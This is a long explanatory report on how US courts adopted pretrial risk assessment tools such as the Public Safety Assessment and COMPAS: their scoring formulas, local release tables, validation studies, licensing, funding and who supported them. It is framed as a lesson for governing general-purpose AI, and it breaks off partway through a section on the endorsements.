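# How risk assessment tools spread through US courts before they were governed, and what that suggests for general-purpose AI

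## What a pretrial risk score is and how a court uses it

A pretrial risk assessment tool uses data from past cases to estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be rearrested before trial. Many US courts use one when they decide who goes home after an arrest and who waits in jail. Staff look up a handful of facts, mostly from criminal records, and software converts them into a score. At an early hearing, the judge sees the score, hears the lawyers' arguments, and may follow or ignore the score.

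These tools are statistically simple. The most common one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), fits on four pages. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now named Arnold Ventures, created it in 2013 and gives it to courts for free. Other tools come from a federal agency, a university and private firms. A press investigation of one commercial tool, COMPAS, made the field famous.

### The bail decision

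More than 10 million people are booked into US jails each year, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026). They usually see a judge within 24 to 36 hours. *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), an article in Harvard Law School's magazine *The Practice*, lists the judge's three options: release the person without asking for money, release the person on bail, or keep the person in jail until a later decision. The hearing does not settle guilt. The judge weighs the chance that the person will fail to return to court or commit a new crime in the meantime against the harm of jailing someone whom the law presumes innocent.

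Cash bail is money that an arrested person must pay or pledge to leave jail before trial. The theory is that someone with money at stake will return to court to get it back. A person who can't raise the sum may go to a bail bondsman, who guarantees it to the court for a fee. Under release on recognizance, called a "signature bond" in Wisconsin, the defendant leaves without paying and signs a promise to return.

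WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) follows one such hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, which was trying out the PSA. The defendant, a 27-year-old father of three, had three open misdemeanor cases and a missed court date, and he had already spent 11 days in jail. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, but his lawyer doubted he could raise the money. The PSA scored him 3 out of 6 for new arrest and 4 out of 6 for missing court, and those scores led to a recommendation of a signature bond. The court commissioner, the official who rules at these hearings, called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation.

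Reformers' main complaint about cash bail is that it makes release depend on savings. Two defendants with the same charge and record leave jail on different days if only one of them has $300. Even a short stay can make someone lose a job or miss a rent payment, and people in jail feel pressure to plead guilty to things they did not do.

Judges have also used bail to detain defendants they thought dangerous, though its only valid purpose was to ensure that defendants returned to court. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), the Supreme Court held that bail set higher than that purpose required was excessive. But a judge could set bail at an amount the defendant could not afford, and nobody had to argue about whether the defendant was dangerous. *Smart Justice?* (Wenzelburger, Yeung and Hartmann, 2025) describes this practice and the bail-bond trade that grew up alongside it from the late nineteenth century.

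There is also little sign that money bail works. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* cites no sound study in which money paid up front improved either court attendance or public safety, while reminders of court dates can raise attendance by roughly 30 to 50 percent. The organization exists to help courts use the PSA, so it has a stake in that reading. But its legal point is harder to dispute. In nearly all states, defendants forfeit the money for missing court but not for committing a new crime, so bail there gives them no financial reason to avoid committing one.

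### From community ties to dangerousness

The first serious attempt to base pretrial release on information about defendants instead of money came in New York in the early 1960s. The Vera Foundation's Manhattan Bail Project gathered facts about defendants' ties to their community, on the theory that people with strong ties would return to court. Wenzelburger and colleagues report that its predictions failed in only 1.6% of cases in a controlled experiment. Vera then developed a 40-item scale that covered factors including marriage, steady work, union membership and previous arrests. The scale estimated only whether a defendant would return to court, and its purpose was to get poor people out of jail.

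Congress took up the idea for the federal courts in the Bail Reform Act of 1966, which barred needlessly detaining people because of their finances and let judges weigh family ties, employment and criminal history. By some estimates, the Act raised federal release rates by as much as 40%. When people on release committed violent crimes, politicians asked why judges could not consider danger as well. The District of Columbia changed its law to allow that in 1970. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 did the same for the federal courts, letting judges hold a defendant before trial as a threat to the safety of another person or the community. The Supreme Court upheld the 1984 Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), reasoning that such detention manages risk rather than punishing the defendant. Many states followed, and *Pretrial Preventive Detention* (2020), from the National Center for State Courts,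 counts at least 22 that allowed some preventive detention by 2019.

Judges could now lawfully consider danger, and they mostly relied on their own sense of who was dangerous. Scales like Vera's fell out of favor. The number of people in jail awaiting trial climbed for more than 20 years after 1983, and crowding and its cost led officials back to statistical tools. They wanted a way to tell whom they could safely release, and by then they had much larger sets of court and arrest records to work with. NCSC's *About Risk Assessment* dates the development reports for tools in Virginia, Ohio and the federal courts to 2009.

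The new tools descend from Vera's scale, but they estimate the risk of rearrest as well as flight, so a score can count against release as easily as for it.

### How the PSA turns a record into a score

The PSA's developers gathered about 1.5 million case records from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half of them, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*. In the rest, the defendant had stayed in jail or the data had gaps. Jailed defendants have no opportunity to miss court, so their cases had to be excluded. The formula is therefore based on people whom judges had already chosen to release.

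From those cases the researchers picked the nine facts that best predicted three outcomes. *Failure to appear* means the person missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or took a similar step. The Dane County defendant who mistook the time and came to court hours late would not count, because the court canceled its planned warrant. *New arrest* means any arrest while on release, including a citation or summons. The third outcome is a new arrest for a violent offense. All nine facts come from records, so the developers dropped Vera's questions about work, which require an interview. They also left out race.

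Each fact carries points, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes in full:

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if also 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
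| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| **Maximum** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

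The software adds up each column and converts the total. For failure to appear, 0 points becomes a score of 1, 1 point becomes 2, 2 points become 3, 3 or 4 points become 4, 5 or 6 points become 5, and 7 points become 6. For new arrest, 0 points becomes a score of 1, 1 or 2 points become 2, 3 or 4 points become 3, 5 or 6 points become 4, 7 or 8 points become 5, and 9 or more points become 6. The violence column produces only a yes-or-no flag, which is yes at 4 points or more.

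A pending charge, though unproven, adds three points to the score for new arrest, as many as a misdemeanor conviction, a felony conviction and a violent conviction combined. Missed court dates can account for five of the seven possible points on the score for failure to appear.

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 30 when police arrest him for theft. He has an older theft charge still open. He also has one misdemeanor conviction, for which he got 30 days in jail. That counts as a prior sentence because the threshold is 14 days, according to *PSA Scoring Grids*, a defense lawyers' reference from NACDL. He missed a hearing last year and another four years ago, and the court issued a warrant both times.

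For failure to appear, Daniel gets 1 point for the open charge, 1 for the conviction, 2 for last year's missed hearing and 1 for the older one. The total is 5 points, which converts to a score of 5. For new arrest, he gets 0 points for age, 3 for the open charge, 1 for the misdemeanor, 1 for the recent missed hearing and 2 for the jail sentence. The total is 7 points, which also converts to a score of 5. For the violence flag, he gets 1 point for the open charge and 1 for the conviction, two points short of the number needed to trigger it.

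Suppose the prosecutor had dropped the older charge the week before the arrest. Daniel's conduct would be the same, but his failure-to-appear and new-arrest points would both fall to 4, so his scores would be 4 for failure to appear and 3 for new arrest.

(Court staff would not do this sum on paper. Arnold Ventures forbids hand scoring, to avoid mistakes, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* explains. Staff enter the nine answers, and the software produces a report for the judge and, in most places, for both lawyers.)

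### The local table

Scores of 5 and 5 have no consequence until someone decides what should follow from them. Each jurisdiction does this in advance in its decision framework, a local table that turns scores into a recommended release condition. Local judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, jail staff and others usually draw it up together. The foundation does not let them change the points, but they decide which condition goes with which scores, and the tables differ a great deal between jurisdictions.

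Daniel's scores put him in the highest of three release levels in Boone County, Missouri, which means a weekly check-in with court staff, according to Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) would give him a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week, plus electronic monitoring or home detention. The electronic monitoring and home detention would not apply if his theft is too minor for state law to permit detention. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* would send him to a detention hearing, but if the prosecutor had dropped that older charge, it would recommend releasing him under standard supervision.

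Places also differ in how they use the violence flag. New Jersey recommends against release when the flag coincides with a violent current charge, if the law permits detention. Arizona Courts recommend maximum conditions for anyone with the flag whom the judge releases. New Orleans moves the defendant up one level. Multnomah County, Oregon, the subject of Lovins and Magnuson's study, calculates the flag but leaves it out of the judge's report for fear of misinforming the judge. That fear has some basis, because most people with the flag are not arrested for a new violent offense. In the data behind the PSA, police arrested 4–11% of people with the flag for such an offense, against 1–3% of people without it. The flag therefore identifies a higher-risk group, but 89–96% of that group had no such arrest.

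The same score also means different things in different places. In Boone County's table, people with a new-arrest score of 5 stay arrest-free 74% of the time. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, lists 55%. So a 5 ranks Daniel against other defendants in the same county, but the probability attached to it varies by county. A county that has just adopted the PSA has no local figure. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research acknowledges this in its guide and suggests that new users look at results from the places where researchers developed and tested the tool until they have their own data.

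The same organization advises that a local table should never include detention, because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it. New Jersey and New Orleans include it anyway. In Multnomah County, judges use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor people they are releasing, not whether to release them. These courts use the PSA in quite different ways, but in all of them the judge can depart from the recommendation.

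### Does it predict, and does it help?

Researchers ask two separate questions about these tools, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. A validation study tests whether people with higher scores miss court or get arrested more often. An outcome evaluation tests whether using the tool changed how many people stayed in jail, missed court or got rearrested, or changed the racial differences in those figures.

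Suppose a county releases 1,000 people, half with low scores and half with high ones, and 50 of the low scorers (10%) and 200 of the high scorers (40%) miss court. The usual summary statistic is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who attended, with ties counting half. Here 80% of the people who missed court have high scores and 60% of those who attended have low ones, so the tool ranks the pair correctly 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). The two people tie 44% of the time. Adding half of the ties gives an AUC of 0.70 (0.48 + 0.22), compared with 0.50 for coin-tossing. That is a good result. Lovins and Magnuson note that most criminal justice tools fall between 0.60 and 0.70.

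None of this shows what the tool did for the county, which needs a comparison to find out. Suppose it holds 2,000 hearings and shows the judge the score in a random half. Without the score, judges release 700 of 1,000 people, and 175 of those (25%) miss court. If judges with the score also release 700 people and 175 miss court, the tool has changed neither number, though its AUC can still be 0.70. Perhaps the judges could already read the same criminal record, ignored the score, or imposed conditions on high scorers that didn't change anyone's behavior. If instead judges with the score release 800 people and 200 miss court, the tool has got 100 more people out of jail with the same 25% missing court, and its AUC could still be 0.70.

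In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson found that 14.5% of people in the lowest failure-to-appear risk group missed court, against 43.2% in the highest, with an AUC of 0.633. They say that they tested the tool and not the court's response to it. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) studied 10,872 New Mexico felony cases in which the defendant was released before trial. They found that court attendance fell from 90% at the lowest score to 48.5% at the highest. Both results are respectable for a validation study.

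*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County of whether showing commissioners the PSA report changed outcomes. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the report in a random half of hearings, and their decisions moved somewhat toward its recommendations. But 28% of defendants in cases with the report went on to new criminal activity, against 27% in cases without it, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly either. One county's trial can't settle the question for other places, but a validation study could not have revealed this result.

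The Dane County researchers delivered their final summary in January 2024, more than six years after the trial began. In New Mexico, one county began using the PSA in 2017, and 12 of the 13 judicial districts were using it by December 2025, when Severson and colleagues published their statewide validation. Patchy records limited their main analysis to two of those districts. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research recommends validating the tool before using it, but allows a place that can't do so to validate it after a year of use. A court can therefore follow the developer's advice and still start using the tool without a local answer to either question.

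To judge how typical that was, we need to establish the order in which courts adopted the tools, evaluations appeared, binding rules arrived, and organized opposition formed. That order also matters for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, which public bodies can now adopt much faster than any county adopted the PSA.

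## Who built the tools and on what terms courts got them

Most counties got their pretrial risk assessment tools from someone else. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, advised that building one was not usually a "do-it-yourself" project unless a county had its own research experts. The Arnold Foundation gave a tool away, Virginia and Ohio built tools that other places copied, and companies such as Northpointe sold software under contract. The cost depended on the supplier, and so did how much a defendant, a researcher or the court itself could find out about the tool.

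### The foundation's national tool

Most earlier tools were each built from a single county's records, according to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The Arnold Foundation wanted one that any court in the country could use. Its records came from the court systems of Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia, plus the federal courts and Washington, D.C., according to *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a slide presentation for North Carolina's courts (Bersch, 2016). The researchers tried hundreds of possible factors, including employment, housing, drug use and mental health. Interview answers about work and housing added no predictive power once the researchers had the strongest predictors, which all came from the criminal record and the current charge. That finding let the foundation drop the interview, which saved much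 of the staff time that other tools require.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2013) announced the PSA on November 14 of that year. It put the number of cases at 750,000, the usable half of the 1.5 million it cited in later announcements. The foundation estimated that fewer than 10 percent of courts then used any data-driven tool for these decisions.

All 120 Kentucky counties had been using the PSA since July 2013, four months before the announcement. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation called the early results there "extremely promising" and said that a few pilot sites and then a national rollout would follow. Four months is a short time to judge a pretrial tool, since many of the people released would still have had open cases. The foundation then added four counties and one city in Arizona, Santa Cruz County in California, and Mecklenburg County in North Carolina, which includes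 Charlotte. A few judges in Colorado also signed up.

In June 2015 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation named 21 more adopters, which would bring the total to 29. They included the state of New Jersey, the rest of Arizona, and the counties around Chicago, Pittsburgh and Milwaukee. The foundation said that the PSA had "proven to be both race- and gender-neutral" and had shown good results in the pilots. One of its two examples was Mecklenburg County, where the jail population had fallen by almost 20 percent. But the foundation measured that decline from the spring of 2014, when the county began working toward using the tool, so some of it may have happened before any judge saw a score.

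By this point, according to Bersch, the PSA's developers had checked it against more than 500,000 cases from three localities and two states. Those were records of past cases, so the check couldn't show how the tool performs once local staff use it to score defendants. Studies of its performance in use at the first pilot sites were still in progress in 2016, while the foundation was expanding to the 21 new places.

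On July 11, 2018, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation made the PSA available to any jurisdiction that wanted it and opened a website with guides, research summaries and a help desk. According to its announcement, *Pretrial Risk Assessment Now Available to All Interested Jurisdictions* (2018), about 40 jurisdictions were using the tool and more than 600 had expressed interest.

In the same announcement, the foundation introduced a seven-member advisory board to guide its research on pretrial risk assessment, including new statistical tests of the PSA. Its members included a retired Cleveland judge, the head of the national association of pretrial agencies, and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) criticizes harmful uses of algorithms. The board's job was to comment on research proposals and recommend which ones to fund, but the foundation's own directors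 made the final choice. The foundation had already decided to release the tool, and the board's duties did not include reviewing that decision.

### What a free tool costs

The PSA was cheap partly because it has no license fee and partly because it needs no interview. Tools that rely on interviews need someone to reach each arrested person within a day or so, ask about work, housing and drug use, and often check the answers. Sarika Ram, writing for the Movement Alliance Project, an advocacy group that opposes risk assessment, collected officials' accounts of what the switch saved them. Harris County, Texas, assessed only about 80 percent of cases with its older interview-based tool, but could assess all of them with the PSA. A county official said in 2017 that the change had cost nothing out of pocket beyond extra staff meetings, because the foundation paid for training and support.

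A county still had to do a good deal of work to adopt the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* describes seven stages, in which local officials decide which offenses count as violent, automate the scoring, adapt the scoring manual to local law, draw up the table of release conditions, set up quality checks, design the report for the judge and train everyone involved. They also need usable records of past missed hearings, which some courts lack. Staffing and data were the main subject of the interviews in seven counties that Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025) report in *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*. They say earlier researchers had paid too little attention to how courts put these tools into practice.

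The foundation published most of its implementation guides in 2018, so the early adopters started without them. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research has since written guidance, mainly for places that began before then, to introduce them to the improved process.

The PSA is free, but the foundation owns the tool and the software. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a US Justice Department profile, lists the tool as proprietary and says that a jurisdiction had to give written consent before adopting it. Anyone can read the formula and work out a score, as the example of Daniel showed.

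The current license is Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Terms of Use*. It bars courts from changing the points and withholds the source code. Courts must score everyone who comes up for a release decision, but they may not base the decision on the score alone. The foundation can demand to see a court's materials on 21 days' notice and can end the license "for any reason or no reason at all."

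The supplier wrote the terms, which amount to binding rules on how a court uses a risk score. They protect the PSA from local changes. This is useful because if each county adjusted the points, a validation study in one county would be of little use in judging the tool's accuracy in another. The core requirements include a quality assurance process, but they do not oblige a court to run a validation study or an outcome evaluation.

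### The research money

The foundation reorganized as Arnold Ventures in early 2019 and that March announced pretrial grants to a new alliance, the National Partnership for Pretrial Justice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arnold Ventures Promises $39 Million for Pretrial Justice Reform* (2019) gives the amount in its title, and Inside Philanthropy's *Presumed Innocent?* reported nearly $40 million for more than 20 groups. Arnold Ventures' *National Partnership Unites Diverse Voices in Pretrial Justice Movement* puts the total at $48 million, probably because it includes earlier grants, as a caption there refers to "new and existing grants." If so, $39 million was new money and the other $9 million was grants that members of the alliance already held.

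The money paid for more than the PSA. New York University received funds to study bail and detention in 1,028 counties, and the RAND Corporation received funds for a randomized trial, in the county that includes Pittsburgh, of giving defendants a public defender at their first hearing. But several grants concerned risk assessment. The Center for Effective Public Policy would help courts use the PSA through the Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research project. RTI International, a research institute, and Stanford University would measure the PSA's impact, and the Center for Court Innovation would study racial disparities in risk models.

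One funder was therefore paying for the tool, for help in adopting it and for much of the research on whether it worked. That is a reason to look closely at the findings, though not to dismiss them. In *Evidence Over Imitation* (2024), a fairly blunt review, Kristin Bechtel of RTI, Cohen and colleagues say that researchers have put much effort into whether the tools predict outcomes but understand little about how local officials use them. To their knowledge, nobody had checked whether pretrial staff were scoring defendants accurately and consistently.

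The implementation project began in August 2019, when Arnold Ventures (2019) named its first five sites, in Alabama, Georgia, North Carolina and Washington State. Under the plan, researchers would first study each site's existing system and data, and local leaders would see the likely effects on their jails before deciding what to change. A judge in Montgomery County, Alabama, expected to have a validated tool at the end of the five-year project.

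This order was more careful than the one in Kentucky in 2013, but it applied to ten sites at most, and any other county could already take the PSA from the website.

### Tools that states built and counties borrowed

Virginia's own tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), dates from 2003, a decade before the PSA. The state later replaced it with a revised version, the VPRAI-R. Ohio's ORAS-PAT is the pretrial part of a set of tools that University of Cincinnati researchers built for the state, with other parts for people on probation or in prison. Both states' tools rely on an interview as well as a criminal record.

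Virginia's judges had VPRAI scores for years before they had a standard way to act on them. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation and the Justice Department funded a controlled experiment that added a decision framework to the VPRAI, a tool the foundation had not built. According to the foundation (2015), the results strongly suggested that pairing a tool with such a framework raises release rates and reduces crime.

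Since public agencies commissioned these tools and the reports behind them are public, other counties could copy them. The best record of which counties did so is Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a database that the Movement Alliance Project put online in February 2020. Its researchers called and emailed officials county by county, mostly in 2019. They found, for instance, that counties in Idaho and New Hampshire were using versions of Colorado's tool. Kershaw County, South Carolina, and Lafayette Parish, Louisiana, were using Kentucky's old tool, which Kentucky had replaced with the PSA in 2013.

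Some counties altered the tools they borrowed. Riverside County, California, rewrote the VPRAI as its own instrument and had consultants validate it. Elsewhere, the project's researchers could not always tell whether anyone had tested the modified version on local defendants. Other counties used the Level of Service Inventory, even though it was designed for people whose cases the courts had already decided.

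Borrowing a tool is risky because, as with the PSA, the same score can go with different results in different counties. Places may also measure the outcome differently. Bechtel and colleagues note that some count the defendants who miss court and others count the missed hearings. Suppose 100 people have four hearings each, and 20 of them miss one. The failure rate is 20 percent by the first method and 5 percent by the second (20 of 400). A county will misread its own scores if it borrows a tool from a place that uses one method and takes its expected failure rates from a place that uses the other.

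Local validation would catch such problems, but many pretrial agencies weren't equipped to do it. In a 2009 Pretrial Justice Institute survey cited by Bechtel and colleagues, only 37 percent of pretrial programs could calculate a rearrest rate, and only 41 percent were using a tool that had been validated in the previous five years. The survey predates the PSA, and record systems have presumably improved since, but it describes the agencies the state tools first spread to.

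A defense lawyer could look up the formula for a state tool such as Ohio's or Virginia's, but it was much harder to learn whether a county using it in another state had changed the points or had ever compared its scores with what defendants went on to do.

### COMPAS as a commercial product

Northpointe created COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998, and its original customers were corrections agencies. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 opinion in *State v. Loomis*, Northpointe designed it to help the state's corrections department place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. COMPAS uses the criminal file and an interview to produce scores for reoffending after release and a score for pretrial risk.

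Wisconsin's bill is on record because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, obtained the contract papers through a records request in 2016. Northpointe's *Addendum* sets out the fees:

| Fiscal year | Software | Training and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $182,500 | $423,500 | $606,000 |
| 2012 | $445,000 | $305,000 | $750,000 |
| 2013 | $615,000 | $251,100 | $866,100 |

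That comes to about $2.2 million over three years. Most of the first year's bill was for services, including 22 three-day training sessions at $4,900 each. As the training wound down, the software fee more than tripled. In 2014 and 2015 the state was to pay for software only.

The contract gave the department unlimited use by unlimited staff for a flat fee, so each additional use of a score cost it nothing. The flat fee can't by itself explain how widely the scores were used, but it did nothing to limit their use. By 2016, Wisconsin was using Northpointe's software at every decision point from sentencing to parole, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported. The developer had told journalists that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

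Northpointe, the seller, also agreed to carry out "norming" studies of Wisconsin's adults and young people in the second year of the contract, at no charge. Norming sets the scale so that a high score means high compared with other people in Wisconsin. It doesn't test whether people with high scores reoffend more often. A buyer could easily mistake norming for such a test.

The company published the general form of its violence score, a weighted combination of facts such as current age, age at first arrest and history of violence. It did not publish the weights, which it treats as a trade secret.

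Daniel could see that an unproven charge had added three points to his new-arrest score, and his lawyer could tell the judge. A defendant scored by COMPAS can check that the questionnaire answers are correct but can't work out how much each one counted.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to testing the tool as a whole. A researcher who has the scores and the later arrest records can measure how well COMPAS predicts, and for whom, without knowing its weights. Journalists did this in 2016 with records from one Florida county. Anyone can read the PSA's formula, but they can't learn from it how the tool performs in a county that won't or can't release its data.

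The vendor now also earns money from the foundation's free tool. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Master Agreement MA-202002 Amendment Number 2* (2025), Northpointe, trading as Equivant, will supply pretrial software to California courts until October 2028. The recurring license fee is $1,500 per user at the discounted list price. The agreement does not name COMPAS. An optional program reads the state's criminal records and fills in part of a pretrial assessment, and the agreement gives the PSA as the example. The program costs between $17,500 and $40,000, depending on the size of the court. To complete the form, it must also be connected to the court's own case system, which costs more. A county can therefore use a free formula and still depend on a company's private software to produce the scores.

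### How many places used each tool

Mapping Pretrial Injustice offers the fullest count by tool, from research in 2019 and early 2020:

| Tool | Supplier | Whole states | Other counties | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | Arnold Foundation | 5 | 59 | 56.3 million |
| ORAS-PAT | Ohio | 5 | 48 | 31.4 million |
| VPRAI | Virginia | – | 43 | 19.9 million |
| VPRAI-R | Virginia | 1 | 16 | 14.3 million |
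| COMPAS | Northpointe | – | 11 | 4.3 million |

These figures are minimums because the researchers counted only the places they could confirm. The last column gives everyone who lives in those places, far more people than the courts scored. The data come from an advocacy group that wants to end risk assessment, so it has some interest in showing that the practice is widespread. But the group got its data by asking the counties, and the 2020 revision of the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017) refers readers to both the database and the federal National Institute of Corrections.

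The PSA was the most widespread single tool, but the Ohio and Virginia tools together covered more people, about 66 million. COMPAS, despite its fame, was by far the smallest of these tools in pretrial use. The table leaves out 49 counties where the researchers found local tools, and 11 more states that had developed their own, though not every county in those states used them. The project estimated that over 60 percent of Americans lived somewhere that used a pretrial tool. The foundation's 2013 figure of under 10 percent was a share of courts rather than people, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the growth was clearly large.

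More recent figures cover only the PSA. Ram reported that at least 10 jurisdictions had switched to it from other tools since February 2020, five had adopted it as their first tool, and three were piloting it. In 2024 Bechtel and colleagues listed Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah as using it statewide. Mapping Pretrial Injustice had counted five states, perhaps because the two sources define statewide use differently. New Mexico was one judicial district short of statewide use by December 2025.

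## Why states and counties adopted them

In a 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used a pretrial assessment tool, and nearly half had adopted one within the previous five years. Free and borrowed tools made that possible, but price was not the only reason counties changed their bail hearings. Jails were expensive, and a growing number of national bodies were urging officials to act.

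### The cost of the jail

Counties and cities pay most of the cost of holding people before trial. Arthur Pepin, who headed New Mexico's court administration, wrote the 2012–13 policy paper of the Conference of State Court Administrators, whose members run the state court systems. He cited an estimate that taxpayers had spent $9 billion on pretrial detainees in 2010, and he linked the growth in jail populations to money bail. Among felony defendants released before trial in the largest urban counties, the share who got out through a bondsman rose from 25% in 1990 to 43% in 2006, while the share released on their own recognizance fell from 42% to 25%.

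The Texas Judicial Council included the paper in its pretrial materials, alongside figures for Texas. People awaiting trial made up about 54% of the state's county jail population at the end of 2009 and about 61% five years later. Wenzelburger and colleagues recount that judges in some places had ordered overcrowded facilities to release inmates. Officials wanted a defensible way to choose whom to let out.

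Pepin argued that many people in jail posed little risk and were there because they lacked money, so a county that measured risk could release them without endangering anyone. He compared the change to *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis's book about a baseball team that won on a small budget by trusting statistics over intuition. He also cited results from three jurisdictions. Harris County, Texas, estimated that its pretrial program had gained it $4.4 million in fiscal year 2010, counting avoided jail costs and the fees it collected. Kentucky released about 70% of defendants, of whom 90% attended every court date and 92% avoided rearrest. Washington, D.C., released 80% without a money bond, and 88% of those released attended every hearing.

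These were good figures, but Kentucky and Washington had changed much more than the information judges received. Kentucky had abolished commercial bail bonding in 1976. Washington's law barred judges from using unaffordable bail to keep someone in jail, and its pretrial agency interviewed defendants within 24 hours of arrest. A county that adopted a risk score but kept its bondsmen copied only one part of either system.

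The savings could also be modest. After Kentucky rewrote its criminal laws in 2011, partly to spend less on inmates, its pretrial jail population fell by 279 people. That is an average of just over two for each of its 120 counties, too few for a jail to need fewer guards.

Crowding alone doesn't explain the timing, either. The number of people in US jails awaiting trial fell somewhat between 2008 and 2013, though it stayed high, and the PSA spread nationally after that. Jail costs made officials receptive, but they had been high for years. The newer developments were a free national tool and respected organizations that recommended using one.

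### What each partner wanted

Politicians of both parties had campaigned on being tough on crime since the late 1960s, which made it risky to propose jailing fewer people. According to the political scientists Wenzelburger and König, in *The liberal dream of smart detention?* (2022), the slogan "smart on crime" let politicians cut detention without looking lenient, because they could say they were releasing only people whom the data showed to be safe.

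Fiscal conservatives mostly wanted to spend less. Wenzelburger and König cite a study of newspaper stories about criminal justice reform, which found that cost overshadowed the other arguments and that conservatives rarely raised ideas such as forgiveness or redemption.

Civil liberties groups wanted fewer people in jail and fairer decisions about who stayed there. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) recommended risk assessment in 2011, partly to reduce racial bias in judges' decisions, though it later changed its position. In July 2012, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) adopted its first major bail proposal in over 25 years. It favored release over detention, in most cases on the defendant's own recognizance (NACDL, *Defense Bar Proposes Pretrial Release Reform*, 2012).

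Sheriffs run most county jails, and in a 2012 resolution the National Sheriffs' Association praised pretrial services programs for reducing crowding, helping sheriffs keep jails safe and easing the burden on taxpayers. Schnacke (2014), who co-wrote a history of bail for the Pretrial Justice Institute, reports that bail insurance companies later pressed the sheriffs for a resolution calling commercial bondsmen indispensable, and the sheriffs refused. The Police Executive Research Forum has since published a report on sheriffs who are changing their pretrial systems, with a section on risk assessment in St. Mary's County, Maryland.

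Police chiefs, by contrast, wanted the tools to help keep dangerous defendants in jail. In 2009 a man on pretrial release shot and killed four police officers in Lakewood, Washington. IACP's *Pretrial Release and Detention Process* (2011), a resolution of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, cited those killings in calling for "dangerousness assessments" of everyone arrested. The chiefs complained that in many states judges could hold a dangerous defendant only by setting bail the defendant could not afford. IACP's *Pretrial Release and Detention Process* (2014) called for validated tools together with laws allowing preventive detention. It cited a study published by the Arnold Foundation and noted that over half of the defendants rated higher-risk were being released.

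A hypothetical county shows how one tool could satisfy all these groups. The tool rates 120 of the county's 200 defendants as low-risk, 50 as moderate and 30 as high-risk. Under cash bail, half of each group can't pay, so 100 people stay in jail. The county then replaces cash bail with a policy of releasing the low-risk group, detaining the high-risk group and holding half of the moderate group, which leaves 55 people in jail. The sheriff has 45 fewer inmates, and the county board expects a smaller bill. Defense lawyers see 60 more low-risk clients go home, and the police chief sees 15 more high-risk defendants held.

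None of them has had to agree on what the tool is for. The defense lawyers would still want most of the 30 high-risk defendants released, with some justification, since most people in Boone County with a new-arrest score of 5 are not rearrested. The police chief would want some of the moderate group detained as well. The national bodies could endorse the tool without settling those questions, but a county had to settle them in its own decision framework.

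### How the endorsements accumulated

The Pretrial Justice Institute was the most active promoter. In June 2010, it and the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the Justice Department's grant-making arm for local justice agencies, convened researchers and practitioners to discuss the tools. The bureau paid for the resulting publication, *State of the Science of Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Mamalian, 2011), and the bureau's acting director wrote in the foreword that validated pretrial risk assessments were "within the reach of every community." The main text was more cautious. It described the research as still developing and devoted sections to poor data, inconsistent definitions of outcomes and the limited capacity of local agencies.

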